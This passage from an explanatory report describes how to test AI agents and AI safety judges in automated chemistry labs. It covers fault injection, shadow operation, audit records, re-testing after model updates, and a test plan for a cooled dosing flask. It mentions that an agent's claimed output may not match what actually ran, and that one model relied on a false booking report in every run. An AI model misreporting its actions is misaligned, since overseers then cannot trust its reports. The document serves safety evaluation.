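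The test needs its own record of what happened. Software at Argonne could drop an agent's command without reporting it, and Tripathi and colleagues warn that a check based on the model's claimed output would approve a result even though the command never ran. For the cooling valve, the test should check the simulated valve's position and ignore the agent's account.

A laboratory should also confirm that each fault occurred as planned. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tried to delay a simulated robot's sensor readings by about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The software had stored only half a second of history, so all three delays came out as 0.5 seconds. Joy discovered and reported this, but a laboratory that didn't check could believe it had tested a severe fault when it had tested a mild one.

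Joy also gave the same faults to a language model and to a fixed script, which helps show whether the model caused a failure. With physical faults, both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs, so the model didn't cause the failures. The study covers one simple task and one older model, with only five runs for each fault at each severity, but the method would work well for a flask. If the flask also overheats under a fixed dosing script when the cooling fails, the laboratory needs to improve the cooling rather than the model.

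Process engineers have already built suitable simulations. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor with adjustable faults. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), software runs an agent's proposed response in a simulated plant that already has the fault, then checks for broken limits, unmet conditions and slow recovery. *LabOSBench* (2026) provides simulated instruments that agents operate through control screens. The tests should also include runs with no fault, as *LabGuard*'s do, to measure unnecessary interventions.

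### Shadow operation

Simulated work may differ from a laboratory's real work, so shadow operation uses live data. A new safeguard or agent records what it would do, but its decisions have no effect, as in the trial period suggested earlier for rules and judges.

This is a good way to measure false blocks, because harmless actions are plentiful. At AutoDNA's rate of about one operation a minute, a judge would review 3,000 operations in a little over two days. Many would be near-copies from the same run and so not independent, so the laboratory should also count separate experiments.

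Shadow operation is much less useful for measuring missed hazards, because if one operation in 10,000 is hazardous, two days of work will probably include none. Shadow operation also suits a judge better than an agent. If a shadow agent would have cooled the flask but the real controller didn't, the later readings don't show what would have happened had the flask been cooled.

### A proposal for auditable laboratories

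Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a way to combine these methods. Some of them also worked on *Safe-SDL*. Their plan, published in October 2026, asks whether checks during a run contain faults and help the system recover, and how much they slow the work. It measures safety in four ways:

- how often the system breaks a safety limit
- the share of hazardous actions it stops
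- the share of normal actions it wrongly stops
- the time from a failure to a safe state

Measuring all four prevents a misleading result, such as a perfect safety record from a system that blocks everything. A system that has never faced a fault might also have no accidents, so the researchers want the results to show how demanding the tests were.

The laboratory would inject labelled faults such as slipped grips, lost communication and overheating. It would also compare runs with and without the safety checks, but only in simulation or in hardware tests that have passed a risk assessment, with the physical interlocks left on. It would set its pass marks before seeing the results, count each whole experiment as one trial, and use statistics that account for conditions shared by experiments in the same batch.

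Every run would have a record of the software version, the exact model, the calibration, the injected faults and the sequence of events. An investigator could replay the record through the safety checks alone, much like shadow operation on past data. They could also replay it in a simulation, or on real equipment for operations that a person has approved. The record would help them determine whether an accident began with a bad proposal from the model, a broken device or a faulty check.

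Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control software but haven't completed the safety tests. Their proposal doesn't cover certification, and hazards missing from its formal rules, including unknown reactions, would need separate controls. For now, the proposal's value is that its claims are specific enough for a test to disprove.

### Why changes weaken the evidence

A test result applies to a particular system doing a particular kind of work. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody had a method for converting a result from one setting to the other. If an agent that has passed 300 tests on dilute dyes starts to handle concentrated reagents, most of that evidence no longer applies.

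A model update changes the system, even if the new model is better overall. He et al. gave two models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, the same instructions and tools. Luna relied on the false booking report in one of 29 runs, and Terra did so in all 25. A laboratory that tested Luna and then switched to Terra would have had no warning of this difference from the earlier results.

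A run of successful updates provides limited reassurance. For an observer with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method succeeds next time, after succeeding n times out of n, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful updates, that chance is six in seven, which is too low to justify skipping the tests.

Evidence for fixed safeguards stays valid longer because a new model doesn't alter a relay or a proof about a permissive. But a new model may push the equipment to its limits more often, so the laboratory should start a new count of trips. Changes to fixed safeguards also need to be controlled. On the trapped-ion system, for instance, somebody has to remember to cancel stored approvals after tightening a limit.

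A workable rule is for the software to block an unattended run if the model, prompt, limits, drivers or list of reagents differ from the tested versions. This requires the provider to keep model versions fixed or announce changes. The laboratory should also keep some of its test hazards private and replace them regularly. Otherwise staff may adjust the prompt until the model passes those tests, without making it better at finding other hazards.

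### A plan for the flask

One example is the stirred flask in which a cold reaction let reagent build up. The full dose could heat the mixture by 200 K, and decomposition starts at 120 °C. The design requires at least 30 °C and a running stirrer before each six-minute dosing command, and it has a separate trip at 60 °C. An AI judge can stop dosing and heating but can't release anything.

The main safety claim is that the mixture could never exceed 80 °C, even if all the unreacted reagent reacted at once. The numbers of trials below are reasonable choices for this example and don't come from a standard.

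| Claim | Test | Trials | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 °C, no more than 10% of the dose is ever unreacted | Measure the heat from small batches at 25, 30 and 35 °C | 9, three at each temperature | A change of reagent, solvent, concentration or dosing time |
| The pump has no permission if the flask is too cold, the stirrer is off or unmixed reagent may be present | Model checking, then every combination on the bench with water | Every state in the model, plus 8 on the bench | A change to the logic or wiring |
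| Each thermometer is accurate to 1 °C | Compare it with a reference at 0, 30 and 60 °C | 3 for each thermometer | Each proof-test interval, or a replacement |
| The trip and the emergency stop halt dosing and heating but leave stirring and cooling on | Operate each one during a run with water | 5 each at first, then 1 at each proof test | A repair or a change of equipment |
| The mixture could never exceed 80 °C after any of ten chosen faults | Real agent and control software with a simulated flask, and the judge turned off | 300, 30 for each fault, with no failures | A change of model, prompt, software or procedure |
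| The judge misses no more than 10% of cases in which reagent builds up | Different simulated cases, with the permissive turned off | 100, with at most 4 misses | A change of model or prompt |
| The judge wrongly stops no more than 1% of harmless experiments | Shadow operation and replayed records | 300, with no false stops | A change of model or prompt, or a new kind of experiment |

The heat measurements come first because the 30 °C limit depends on them. If they showed that 30 °C was too cold, as it was at the dye factory, the laboratory would have to choose a new limit before testing anything else.

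The five trials of the trip show that it works and how fast it acts, but they are too few to establish a failure probability as low as 0.01. If all 300 fault tests succeed, the failure rate across that mix of faults is probably below 1%, but the 30 runs for any one fault show only that the failure rate for that fault is probably below 10%. Each run involves about ten decisions that take a minute each, so the 300 runs need about 50 hours of the agent's time, and the laboratory can do several runs at once.

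The first version of this design should fail if the controller and the permissive share a thermometer that sticks at 35 °C. The controller's target is 30 °C, so it keeps cooling, and the flask falls to 0 °C. The permissive still receives 35 °C and allows dosing. By the end, half the dose is unreacted, as in the original example, and the mixture could reach 100 °C even before anybody warms it.

A second thermometer of a different kind would fix this if the permissive used the lower of the two readings. The laboratory would then repeat the logic checks and all 300 fault tests, because the repair could have introduced a new fault.
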